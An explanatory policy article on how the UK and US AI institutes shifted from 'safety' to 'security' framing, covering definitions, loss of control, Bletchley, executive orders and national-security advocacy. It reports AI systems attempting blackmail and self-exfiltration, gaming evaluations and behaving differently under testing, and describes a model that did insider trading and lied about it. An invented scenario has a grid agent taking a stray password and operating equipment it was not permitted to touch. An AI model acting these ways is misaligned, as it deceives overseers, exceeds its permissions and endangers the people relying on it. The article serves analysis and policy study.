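# From AI Safety to AI Security: How Governments Changed Their Institutions and Language from 2025

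## What "safety" and "security" mean in AI policy

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June 2025 the US Department of Commerce turned its own AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both bodies date from 2023, and much of their work is testing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They are called the UK institute and the US centre from here on, whatever their names were at the time. In everyday English "safety" and "security" are near synonyms, but in engineering they belong to separate professions with their own methods and standards, and in AI policy people use both words in several incompatible ways.

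### The engineering distinction

Safety engineers worry about unintended harm from causes such as a worn brake or a sensor that misreads fog, while security engineers worry about adversaries who look for ways to cause harm. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) applies this distinction to AI. It defines safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm, and security as its resilience to intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations.

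In their example, Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line and attaches a checksum, a short value computed from the text. Bob repeats the computation, and if the results differ, he knows that noise has corrupted something. The checksum doesn't protect against Eve, who alters the message on purpose, because she can compute a new one for her version. To detect Eve's changes, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key that only she and Bob hold. Eve may do the same damage to the message as noise, but unlike noise, she adapts to the defence.

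An adversary also changes how risk is assessed. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) explains that accident risks stay fairly stable, so engineers can estimate them from past data and work to reduce the average. But an attacker who controls the conditions that cause a one-in-a-million fault can trigger it every time. Suppose L(d, x) is the loss from design d under conditions x. Safety engineers typically look for the d that minimises the average L over the conditions likely to occur, while security engineers look for the d that minimises the largest L an adversary can cause by choosing x. This is why security researchers tend to reject a defence once a single attack gets through it.

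Research funding and law also treat safety and security separately. Qi and colleagues note that a US National Science Foundation programme on safe machine learning excluded research on adversaries, while DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded that research through a separate programme. American makers of medical devices already had to manage safety risks when the Food and Drug Administration issued extra guidance in 2014 to make sure they also considered hackers. Congress followed with legislation in 2022.

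Safety and security can also be distinguished by the direction of the harm. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All *anquan* Is the Same"), borrows a formula from Bloomfield and Rushby in which safety is about the system harming its environment and security is about the environment harming the system. For a train or a chemical plant, this test mostly agrees with the test of whether there is an adversary. For AI, the two easily conflict, as they do in cases of misuse, where a person uses an AI system for a harmful purpose. If someone gets a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent, there is an adversary, which points to security, but the harm goes from the system to its environment, which points to safety.

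### Misalignment and loss of control

Misalignment fits the scheme even less well. An AI system is misaligned when its aims or behavior conflict with what its developers or users intend. Lin and colleagues class misaligned objectives under safety, alongside software bugs, because no outsider has attacked the system. But unlike a bug, a capable misaligned system might react to people's attempts to find the problem.

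*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that AI systems in controlled experiments have attempted blackmail and self-exfiltration, which means copying themselves out of the computers that hold them. These behaviours appeared only under specific circumstances, and the document treats them as possible early warnings. A more immediate problem is that models now find loopholes in evaluations, the structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. This happens often enough that the people who build evaluations count it among their main concerns. If a model can also tell a test from real use, its failure rate in testing is a poor guide to its failure rate afterwards. Testers then have to plan for something that works around their checks, as security engineers do, even though there is no human attacker.

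Some security specialists count risks from AI systems themselves as part of AI security. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) includes the use of information security techniques to contain "potentially malicious AI agents". An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with some independence. The experts convened for the paper put studying how an AI might attack the infrastructure it runs on among the ten most cost-effective things the field could do. Some of the paper's authors disclose that they work for companies that sell testing or monitoring of such systems, and these companies stand to gain from a wide definition. But the reasoning doesn't depend on them. Peter Kyle (2025), the British technology secretary who renamed the UK institute, told Parliament within days of the change that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious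 people.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer effectively oversee, correct or stop an AI system. Most writers have misalignment in mind as the cause, but a misaligned system that its operators can switch off at will is still under their control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that enough disruption by AI could also cause loss of control, even if no AI ended up in charge of anything. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues also describe a "passive" form, in which society comes to rely so heavily on AI for its decisions that human control wears away.

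There is no agreement on how serious a situation must be to count as "loss of control". Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for systems outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), uses a lower threshold, applying the term when people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called the term "poorly defined to date", and on the loosest reading it covers a chatbot that bypasses one of its own guardrails. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has responded with a scale of warning levels from 0 to 5, which seems more sensible than looking for a single threshold.

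### Three senses of "AI security"

"AI security" can mean protecting models, preventing misuse or serving national security, and officials switch between these meanings, sometimes within one document.

Protecting models means defending the AI system itself from attack. Attackers can poison its training data or slip instructions into the text it reads so that it works for them (prompt injection). Above all, they can steal its weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training and that largely determine what it does. Gekker and colleagues describe weights as the product of billions of dollars of research and a priority target for foreign intelligence services. They estimate that private funding could protect an AI company against moderately sophisticated attackers in about a year and against highly sophisticated ones in two or three. Protecting it against a state with a billion-dollar budget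 would take at least five years and active government help, which is one reason governments get involved in a technical problem inside companies.

Security can also mean preventing misuse, which protects the public rather than the model. People can misuse a model even when it works as intended and its weights are secure. This sense dominates *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the UK government's February 2025 press release on the AI Security Institute's new name, which lists chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Theft can lead to misuse, because someone who steals the weights can retrain the model to drop its refusals. But some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, which leaves no secret weights to steal but doesn't remove the risk of misuse.

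National security is the loosest of the three senses because it covers protecting both the state and its position among other states. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) tasked the US centre with evaluating AI capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical ...". This work overlaps heavily with misuse. But the centre's duties also include assessing the state of international AI competition and helping to "ensure U.S. dominance of international AI standards", neither of which protects anyone from a dangerous model. The word "security" has never appeared in the US centre's name, including its latest, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (Reuters, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026).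 National security also carries a political force that the other senses lack, which interests scholars of securitization, the practice of presenting an issue as an existential threat so that an audience accepts exceptional measures.

"Safety" has a wide and a narrow sense too. Bengio and colleagues call an AI system safe if it is unlikely to cause harm, "whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions", and secure if it resists technical interference such as cyberattacks and leaks. Under these definitions, safety covers nearly everything and security is a specialism. Lin and colleagues object that using "safety" so broadly hides which tools a given risk calls for. Qi and colleagues found that some writers from the security community treat safety as a branch of security. The wide sense of safety is more useful for following government policy because the early institutes used it. In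 this sense, AI safety means preventing harm from AI systems whatever the cause, including accidents, misalignment and, in broad usage, social harms such as bias. AI security then means protection against hostile actors, though it is necessary to check each time which of the three jobs a speaker means.

### A contrast from Congress's researchers

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a July briefing for members of the US Congress on Executive Order 14409. President Trump signed the order, which deals mainly with AI and cybersecurity, in June 2026. According to the briefing, the order reflects "an apparent shift in focus from AI safety" to AI security. The briefing gives "encoding alignment with human values" as an example of safety, and protecting AI from external threats such as cyberattacks as an example of security.

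This fairly describes where federal attention has moved. Both phrases follow an "e.g.", so they are examples rather than definitions, but readers will naturally take them as opposites, and read that way they leave out a lot. If a medical chatbot gives the wrong dose because it had too little training data, that is a safety failure that has little to do with human values. "Protecting AI" leaves out protecting people from those who use AI, although the order directs agencies to assess how advanced models might be used in offensive cyber operations. "External" leaves out an agent already inside the network with a valid login.

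The briefing itself describes a counterexample, a presidential memorandum, also from June 2026, on speeding up the use of AI for national security. The memorandum requires the systems that agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The last two are words that alignment researchers would use.

### One incident under three labels

An invented case helps show why the choice of words matters. A regional electricity company uses an AI agent to plan maintenance on its grid. The agent can read network data and draft work orders, but it is not allowed to operate equipment. One night, an order requires a power line to be switched off by six in the morning, and the engineer who should approve the switching doesn't answer. The agent finds the engineer's password in an old log file, uses it to log in and opens the circuit breaker. A neighbouring line overloads, and a town loses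 power for forty minutes. Staff notice the login and cut off the agent's access without difficulty.

No outsider took part, and the agent was trying to finish its job. The company now has to call the event something. In a country with ordinary regulators, the labels would plausibly lead to different places:

| Label | Who investigates | What they test | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | The company's safety engineers and the energy regulator | How often the agent makes dangerous switching decisions across ordinary maintenance jobs | An interlock on the breaker; human sign-off before any switching |
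| Breach | The company's security team, the national cybersecurity agency, perhaps the police | Whether an outsider steered the agent, and what else the password opens | New passwords, none of them in log files; tighter network permissions |
| Control failure | The model's developer, perhaps with a government testing body such as the UK institute | Whether the agent registered that it lacked permission, and whether it does the same when nothing suggests a test | Closer monitoring, less autonomy, retraining, a warning to everyone else who runs the same model |

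The most obvious danger is that the members of the breach inquiry find no intruder, change the password and close the file, leaving the agent just as inclined to get round the next obstacle. The accident inquiry is better placed to catch the fault, but its engineers will tend to measure it as a rate. Zhao's comparison of the two professions lists failure rates and coverage of known hazards as typical safety evidence, and blocked attack paths as typical security evidence. Suppose the engineers find that the agent misbehaves once in ten thousand jobs. That rate would be misleadingly low if the agent misbehaves nearly every time a deadline, an absent supervisor and a stray password coincide, because on another company's network that might happen every week.

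"Control failure" is the label that directs attention to the agent's own conduct, and therefore to the other places where the same model is running. But a developer could spend months investigating why the model acted as it did while the password stays in the log, where a human intruder could find it. Grid engineers may also misunderstand the phrase. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that "control" in engineering usually means regulating a running system so that it does what one wants. The night's events easily count as "loss of control" in the loosest sense of the term. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), however, limits the term to catastrophic cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and this incident required only cutting off one login.

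The labels may also determine who is liable. Qi and colleagues describe two situations under US law, where liability for AI is still unclear. A company that installed no safeguards could be liable when its model fails and causes damage. If the company followed best practice and a user deliberately bypassed the safeguards, the causal link between the company and the damage may be broken. The grid agent matches neither situation well, because the system itself bypassed the barrier. A sensible inquiry would examine the exposed password as a security flaw, the agent's use of it as misaligned behaviour and the blackout as an accident, all at the same time. But each agency has a limited remit, and the first label applied to an incident tends to determine which agency handles it.

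### When one word covers both

The distinction between safety and security is harder to express in languages that use one word for both. Chinese normally uses *anquan*. French *sécurité* and German *Sicherheit* can also carry both meanings, and a translator who used them for the old and new names of the UK institute would produce the same name twice. French also has *sûreté*, but its meaning varies by field. It means protection against malicious acts in aviation and the prevention of accidents in nuclear power.

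Zhao, of Wuhan University, opens with the British renaming and argues that using *anquan* for both safety and security does practical damage. In Zhao's example, a self-driving car's safety file shows a precaution for every hazard the engineers identified. An attacker then gets past the signature check on software updates and changes a threshold in the car's perception system. Reviewers who think of both hazards and attacks as *anquan* problems may ask whether the list of hazards is complete but never ask for an analysis of possible attackers. Zhao proposes keeping *anquan* for safety and using *anbao*, a word familiar from guarding people and buildings, for security. Because Chinese laws and national standards already have *anquan* in their titles, Zhao would start with new papers and textbooks and leave the official names alone.

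The Russian word *bezopasnost* also covers both safety and security, and Qi and colleagues recall that clarifying the difference was a basic condition of past cooperation on nuclear risks. The United States could often share techniques for preventing nuclear accidents, but sharing its methods against theft and sabotage might have exposed weaknesses in its own defences. Negotiators therefore had to establish which of the two they were offering. Similarly, Qi and colleagues warn that if a government proposes talks on "AI safety" and means to include attacks and stolen models, partners who know the nuclear precedent may be surprised to find those topics on the agenda.

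## 2023 and 2024: the first AI safety institutes and their remits

*Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, which the UK government published when it founded the institute in November 2023, defines AI safety as the understanding, prevention and mitigation of harms from AI. These harms may be "deliberate or accidental" and may be psychological, social or economic as well as physical. The document defines AI security much more narrowly, as the protection of AI systems from people who attack them or steal from them. By these definitions, using a chatbot to help make a chemical weapon is a safety problem, but in February 2025 ministers gave chemical weapons as an example of why the institute should have "security" in its name.

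### From taskforce to institute

The UK institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced in April 2023 with £100 million of funding (UKTN, 2023). In September the government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce and defined frontier models as those that might "severely threaten public safety and global security".

Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur, chaired the Frontier AI Taskforce. In its *First progress report* (2023), he recalled that when he arrived in June, his department of roughly 1,500 civil servants had one frontier AI researcher. The report opens with two dangers: AI that is good at writing software could increase cyber threats, and AI that is good at modelling biology could increase biological ones. Three of the seven advisers it names came from national security: Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the signals intelligence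 agency GCHQ; Matt Collins, the deputy national security adviser; and Alex van Someren, the chief scientific adviser for national security. The other advisers included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the leading alignment researcher Paul Christiano, and a family doctor.

The security services advised the taskforce, while its research staff came from universities, AI companies and non-profits that study catastrophic risks. Its first partners were similarly mixed. Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity firm, worked on cyberattacks, and ARC Evals specialised in testing whether a model could copy itself and adapt without help. The Collective Intelligence Project sent its two founders to develop "social evaluations".

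Sunak announced on 26 October that the taskforce would become a permanent institute, according to *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023), a letter from the then technology secretary to a House of Lords committee. The institute opened on 2 November, the second day of the first global AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park. Ministers promised to maintain the taskforce's 2024–25 funding level each year until 2030, as long as the institute could show that it still needed the money. The institute was not a regulator, would not certify models as safe and had no say over whether companies released them.

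The founding document sets four priorities for its evaluations:

- **Dual-use capabilities:** how much a model helps malicious people with cybercrime, chemistry and biology, disinformation or getting hold of weapons.
- **Societal impacts:** psychological effects, loss of privacy, manipulation, biased outputs, discrimination and damage to democracy.
- **System safety and security:** whether safeguards hold against users who try to break them, and whether a model's weights are secure.
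- **Loss of control:** whether a model can deceive its operators, replicate by itself or adapt when people try to intervene.

Misuse and attacks on safeguards involve a hostile person, but bias and loss of control can occur without one, and the document says loss-of-control testing is meant to avoid "accidents". In its launch press release, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the UK government promised work on everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely, which it called the most unlikely risk but an extreme one.

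### What governments agreed at Bletchley Park

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. Its passage on frontier models gives equal weight to two sources of substantial risk, intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The signatories were "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they also mentioned disinformation.

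The declaration mentions bias in an earlier paragraph about AI in daily life, where the signatories affirmed the need to address fairness, privacy and "bias mitigation", among other issues. They called these issues critically important, but the agenda they set focused on frontier risks. A UK government statement to Parliament after the summit likewise described misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability as particularly pressing. The declaration committed its signatories to build a shared understanding of the risks and to develop their own policies, but it included no means of enforcement.

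On the second day, the leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to collaborate on testing new models before and after release, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). The tests were to cover "national security, safety and societal risks". China had endorsed the declaration but was not part of this smaller group.

### Executive Order 14110 and the US centre

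President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the summit opened. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) 270 days to produce guidelines for testing AI. NIST is a measurement and standards agency within the Department of Commerce. The order directed it to focus its benchmarks on capabilities that could cause harm, for example in cybersecurity and biosecurity.

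The order's strictest provisions applied to "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. It gave three examples of how a model might do so:

- by making it substantially easier for non-experts to design or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- by enabling powerful cyberattacks through automated discovery of software flaws
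- by evading human control "through means of deception or obfuscation"

Anyone developing such a model had to report on its training, the protection of its weights and the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. Until NIST issued guidance, companies had to include any tests they had run relating to biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and self-replication. The duty provisionally covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industry's contribution to national defence.

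The rest of the order was much broader, covering discrimination in hiring and housing, workers' rights, consumer protection and privacy. Even its definition of red-teaming includes "discriminatory outputs" among the flaws to look for.

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US centre on 1 November, during a visit to Britain for the summit. According to the White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023), it would evaluate dangerous capabilities and write technical guidance for regulators on watermarking AI-generated content, algorithmic discrimination, transparency and privacy. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) added standards for the "safety, security, and testing" of models. Neither announcement mentioned loss of control, which became part of the centre's work through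 the executive order's definition of dual-use models. Bias was more explicit in the American plans, since regulators were supposed to use the centre's guidance on discrimination when writing and enforcing rules.

Congress provided $10 million to set up the US AI Safety Institute in the 2024 fiscal year, according to the Insights Association's *NIST Launches AI Safety Institute*. That was less than a tenth of Britain's initial investment in its AI taskforce. Elizabeth Kelly became the US institute's first director.

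### Testing agreements and the TRAINS taskforce

Biden's order required companies to report their test results to the government but did not give government testers access to the models, so the US AI Safety Institute had to negotiate for access. On 29 August 2024 it announced memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI, under which it would receive major new models before and after their public release. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes joint research on evaluating and reducing risks, and feedback to the companies on "potential safety improvements", prepared in close collaboration with the UK institute.

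These agreements were a gain for the centre because a test before release can still influence what a company does. But they covered only two developers, and Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that they were not legally binding. The announcement mentions no power to delay or stop a release. It also describes the evaluations as building on Biden's order, which President Trump revoked less than five months later.

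On 20 November 2024 the US centre announced a taskforce devoted entirely to national security. Its name, TRAINS, stands for Testing Risks of AI for National Security. The centre chaired it, and the NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists its first members:

- the Department of Defense, including the National Security Agency and the department's digital and AI office
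- the Department of Energy, with ten national laboratories
- the Department of Homeland Security and its cybersecurity agency
- the National Institutes of Health

TRAINS members were to develop new tests and carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming. The announcement lists nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. It doesn't mention bias, privacy or loss of control, though the list ends with "and more". Two months before leaving office, the Biden administration had therefore given the US centre a security programme that included all three of the "demonstrable risks" the Trump administration would name in June 2025, but under Biden this programme was part of a wider remit. TRAINS survived the change of government, and by May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies.

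### Was the UK institute's focus on security "from the start"?

When the UK government announced the institute's new name in February 2025, Hogarth claimed in an accompanying statement that its focus "from the start has been on security". This is wrong if security means protecting AI systems from attackers, as it did in the founding document, because that was only part of one of four priorities. The claim is more accurate if security means preventing misuse, as it mostly does in the 2025 press release. Misuse was the largest part of the early work, but the institute also studied and published on bias and loss of control.

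Several of the institute's early documents show its emphasis on misuse. The founding document argues that only governments can run some national security tests, because these require very sensitive knowledge, and gives this as one reason for having a state institute. In February 2024, Hogarth (2024), in *Third progress report*, chose chemical and biological capabilities and cyber offence as the institute's two lines of work on misuse. By then, according to AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), its researchers had found that language models' accuracy on 101 microbiology questions had risen from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023, and that simple prompts could immediately break a model's safeguards. (AISI is the abbreviation the institute has used under both names.) That May, in AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024), Hogarth wrote about agents mainly in terms of how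 they might help "a malicious actor" with cybercrime or with chemical and biological weapons.

The published record may understate the security work. In their November 2024 review, *Our First Year*, the institute's director and chief technology officer, Ilott and Leung, wrote that they could not release all their results because these often contained sensitive material.

But Hogarth's February 2024 report also announced two research directors from outside security, as the word is ordinarily used. Geoffrey Irving was best known for "debate", a proposal to align AI systems more capable than people by having them argue against each other before a human judge. Chris Summerfield, a cognitive neuroscientist at Oxford, joined to lead the work on societal impacts.

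At its launch at Bletchley, the institute had also shown governments a study of misalignment by its partner Apollo Research, which involved no attack or misuse. A language model managed a simulated share portfolio for a company in trouble. It knew that insider trading was illegal, but when a simulated colleague passed on a tip about a merger, it bought the shares 70% of the time. When its manager asked about the tip, it frequently lied. AISI warned that this single demonstration did not show how often such behaviour would occur in real use.

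The work on bias is the hardest to reconcile with Hogarth's claim. Institute researchers wrote profiles of teenagers with different interests and personalities, then asked a language model to act as a friend and recommend a career. They varied the teenager's sex and the parents' occupations. For a teenager who liked French and history and had affluent parents, one model suggested becoming a diplomat in 93% of its answers and a historian in 4%. When the parents were less affluent, the figures were 13% and 74%. The researchers chose to test career advice because it could affect what a real user went on to earn.

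The institute's main publications show how its coverage changed:

| Subject | Founding document, November 2023 | Approach to evaluations, February 2024 | Test results, May 2024 | First-year review, November 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological and cyber misuse | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safeguards | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomy and loss of control | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Societal impacts | Yes, including bias | Yes, including bias | No | Yes, but bias not mentioned |

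The May 2024 results covered five models already in public use. AISI (2024) tested whether they could help with cyberattacks, had expert knowledge of chemistry and biology, and could act as agents in ways that people might find difficult to control. Loss of control therefore remained part of the programme, but the published results did not cover societal impacts.

The institute had therefore started to publish less about bias well before the subject was dropped from its remit. In February 2024, its researchers already planned to follow the careers study with work on psychological effects and on how AI influences people's beliefs. By November, the institute had evaluated 16 models. Ilott and Leung still listed "the impacts on society" among its subjects that month, but the social danger they described was that AI might "persuade and manipulate populations".

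## 2023 to 2025: how safety advocates turned to national security arguments

Like ministers and security agencies, some of those who most feared an AI catastrophe, including one caused by misaligned systems, argued for treating AI as a security problem. They began before either institute existed. In November 2022 the US State Department commissioned Gladstone AI, a four-person company, to write a report on AI risks, according to GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*. Two other widely discussed texts followed in June 2024 and March 2025. All three describe similar dangers but make very different recommendations.

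### From a licensing agency to a Manhattan Project

Gladstone released its report, *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), in March 2024. The report starts from the leading labs' declared aim of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that outperforms people in every economically and strategically relevant domain. It argues that competition pushes the labs to spend on capabilities at the expense of safety and security. Weak security makes it easier for an adversary to steal a model and use it as a weapon against the United States, and weak safety makes a lab more likely to lose control of its own system. The report concludes that the government must intervene because both risks grow as the technology spreads.

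Harris and colleagues call these risks "WMD-like", meaning comparable to weapons of mass destruction. They argue that the possible scale of an alignment failure makes it a national security matter, even though it can happen without an enemy.

They mostly proposed regulation. The government would start with interim safeguards and export controls, then train officials, fund alignment research and create an agency that could license AI development. Later it would seek a treaty and an international body to check compliance. The report measures safety margins in "breakout timelines", the time an actor would need to train from scratch a model as good as the current best. In its example, the rules are designed so that training a model equal to GPT-4 would take 18 months, even under worst-case assumptions. A disclaimer states that the report does not reflect the State Department's views.

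Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's team for controlling superhuman AI, reached a more warlike conclusion in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays from June 2024. His argument runs through the chapters *The Free World Must Prevail* and *IV. The Project*:

1. Superintelligence, AI much smarter than people, could squeeze a century of military progress into less than a decade. In the 1991 Gulf War, a technological lead of 20 to 30 years let the US-led coalition destroy over 3,000 Iraqi tanks while losing 31. A lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.
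2. China can compete, because it builds power stations faster than the United States and can steal algorithms from poorly guarded American labs.
3. A lead buys safety. A country that is two years ahead can stop for six months to check that its systems are under control, but a country that is two months ahead will feel it has to keep racing.
4. A treaty would be unstable, because each side would fear that the other was about to break out and win.
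5. Start-ups can't withstand Chinese espionage, and no chief executive should have sole command of such a weapon. The US government will therefore take charge of an AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

In *V. Parting Thoughts*, Aschenbrenner called this position "AGI realism" and dismissed calls for an indefinite pause as naive. But he warned that the new systems might be something "we cannot yet fully control".

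In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI (Tegmark 2024, *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*). *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) credits Aschenbrenner with bringing this idea into the mainstream, though people in Silicon Valley had discussed it for years.

### Deterrence by sabotage

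*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argued that a project of this kind would invite attack. Dan Hendrycks runs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers.

A state that races to build superintelligence endangers every other state if it loses control of it, and may be able to dominate them if it keeps control. Its rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project, however likely they think loss of control is. They also have the means, because large data centres are easy to find and hard to defend, and hackers can spoil a training run in ways that look like ordinary bugs. Building underground takes three to five times as long and doesn't keep out hackers or disloyal staff. A state that understands this should expect its rivals to disable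 the project before it is finished.

Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and they claim that it already exists. They describe how states could escalate from spying to covert sabotage, then to open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centres and wider hostilities. To limit escalation, they recommend that governments make clear in advance what they would do, put data centres far from cities and accept inspections that can show whether a project is an ordinary chatbot service or an attempt to build superintelligence.

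Much of the argument is about loss of control. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a human. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take one year. They consider losing control "highly likely and the default" if people run such a process at full speed. The paper uses "AI security" to cover protection against both terrorists and this danger, which may involve no hostile person.

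Aschenbrenner wanted model weights to be secure against Chinese intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues think this would take years, drive away the many Chinese researchers at American labs and make sabotage more likely, so they aim only to keep weights from terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, point out that this requires a fine balance, with security strong enough to stop terrorists but weak enough for rival states to monitor and sabotage each other's projects.

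### Advocates who chose the framing for its audience

Aschenbrenner described his main claim as "not normative, but descriptive". Hendrycks and colleagues defended treating AI as a national security issue by comparing it with nuclear, chemical and biological technology. Both present security as the right way to understand the problem, and any claim that they chose it to win over politicians would be a guess.

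Other advocates have openly discussed their tactics. *Making a conservative case for alignment*, a post from after the 2024 US election, describes frames that its authors had been "actively pitching to Republican lawmakers" for months in case Donald Trump won. The post mentions a survey in which more than 98% of alignment researchers and effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources) did not identify as conservative. *Aligning AI Safety Projects with a Republican Administration* predicted that the change of government would require new "strategy and framing", because national security would probably dominate any AI regulation for four years.

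Safety advocates were already using national security arguments before the election. In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, the policy writer Anton Leicht recalls that in 2023 they made this case to conservatives and a case about big technology companies to liberals. This worked because few politicians had a view of their own. By the time Leicht wrote, AI safety had a reputation as Biden-era regulation, and politicians who already had opinions were harder to brief.

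Leicht also warned that a politician who repeats the security case will have to explain how AI security differs from AI safety, and that the answer "cannot be 'security sounds great to Republicans'". A reader of Leicht's essay suggested that safety is about the harm we might do to others, while security is about the harm others might do to us. This distinction is easy to remember, but it wrongly classifies an American lab losing control of its own model as a safety problem rather than a security problem.

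### What the security case offers

Dean Ball wrote in *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership* that after Trump's victory, many people in AI safety believed Republicans were against them. A security argument gives a Republican government a reason to act that doesn't depend on sympathy for regulation. It also brings in agencies with money, security clearances and access to secret information. Like the UK institute's founders, Hendrycks and colleagues argue that some tests need a government because they draw on secret knowledge. Aschenbrenner similarly thinks no company can resist espionage without help from the intelligence services.

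Treating catastrophic risk as the state's responsibility also means the public no longer has to rely on companies' promises. Aschenbrenner was unwilling to "stake the lives of every American" on the labs' safety commitments. This argument does not depend on the rest of his essay.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, showed how the approach works in practice when it responded to Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order on AI and cybersecurity. Rosen and O'Brien, in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, welcome the order and note that it takes up several recommendations from a recent IAPS memo. They and their colleagues then ask for more:

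- tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities and for automated AI research, as well as for cyber capabilities
- coverage of models that companies use only internally, often long before any public release
- research on alignment and control, so that defenders can rely on AI agents near critical infrastructure
- government specialists in biosecurity and loss of control
- access for independent evaluators

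Most of these requests would fit easily into a 2023 safety agenda, but IAPS attaches them to a task security agencies already have. It presents alignment research, for example, as a condition of good cyber defence. The weakness of this approach is that an agency can adopt the cyber tests and ignore everything else on the list.

### A race with China

Critics of the security framing think it helps cause the race it describes. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that Aschenbrenner's account is "performative", because a government that believes it is in a race to the death will act accordingly. The paper uses the work of securitization scholar Nathan Sears to contrast treating a danger as a threat to one nation, which favours force and deterrence, with treating it as a threat to humanity. Lawfare noted in August 2024 that Aschenbrenner was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based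 on his thesis, and called for closer scrutiny of his assumptions.

Aschenbrenner replies that China will notice the importance of AGI whatever Americans write, and that only a comfortable lead leaves time for safety. This assumes that leaders would know how far ahead they were and would be willing to give up some of the lead. His own scenario casts doubt on both assumptions. In it, officials are deciding whether to delay a training run by three months when intelligence reports indicate that China has stolen the weights. Hendrycks and colleagues also fear that officials in a race would accept a double-digit chance of losing control. They contrast this with Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, who would accept no more than a three-in-a-million risk that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

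Security arguments can also support cooperation. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the United States worked with the Soviet Union and China on weapons of mass destruction out of self-preservation. After the Soviet collapse, the Nunn-Lugar programme helped secure loose nuclear and chemical material in Russia. Mark Beall, who co-wrote the Gladstone report, distinguishes two races in his talk *DoD & AGI Preparedness*. He describes the contest with China as familiar great-power politics, and the race towards superintelligence as "alien to our strategic thinking" because it does not pit nations against each other.

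American policy has adopted the part of this message about competition more readily than the rest, as the US centre's duties since June 2025 show. The critics expected something like this, but governments had many reasons to compete with China that did not come from AI safety advocates.

### Secrecy and the narrowing of risk

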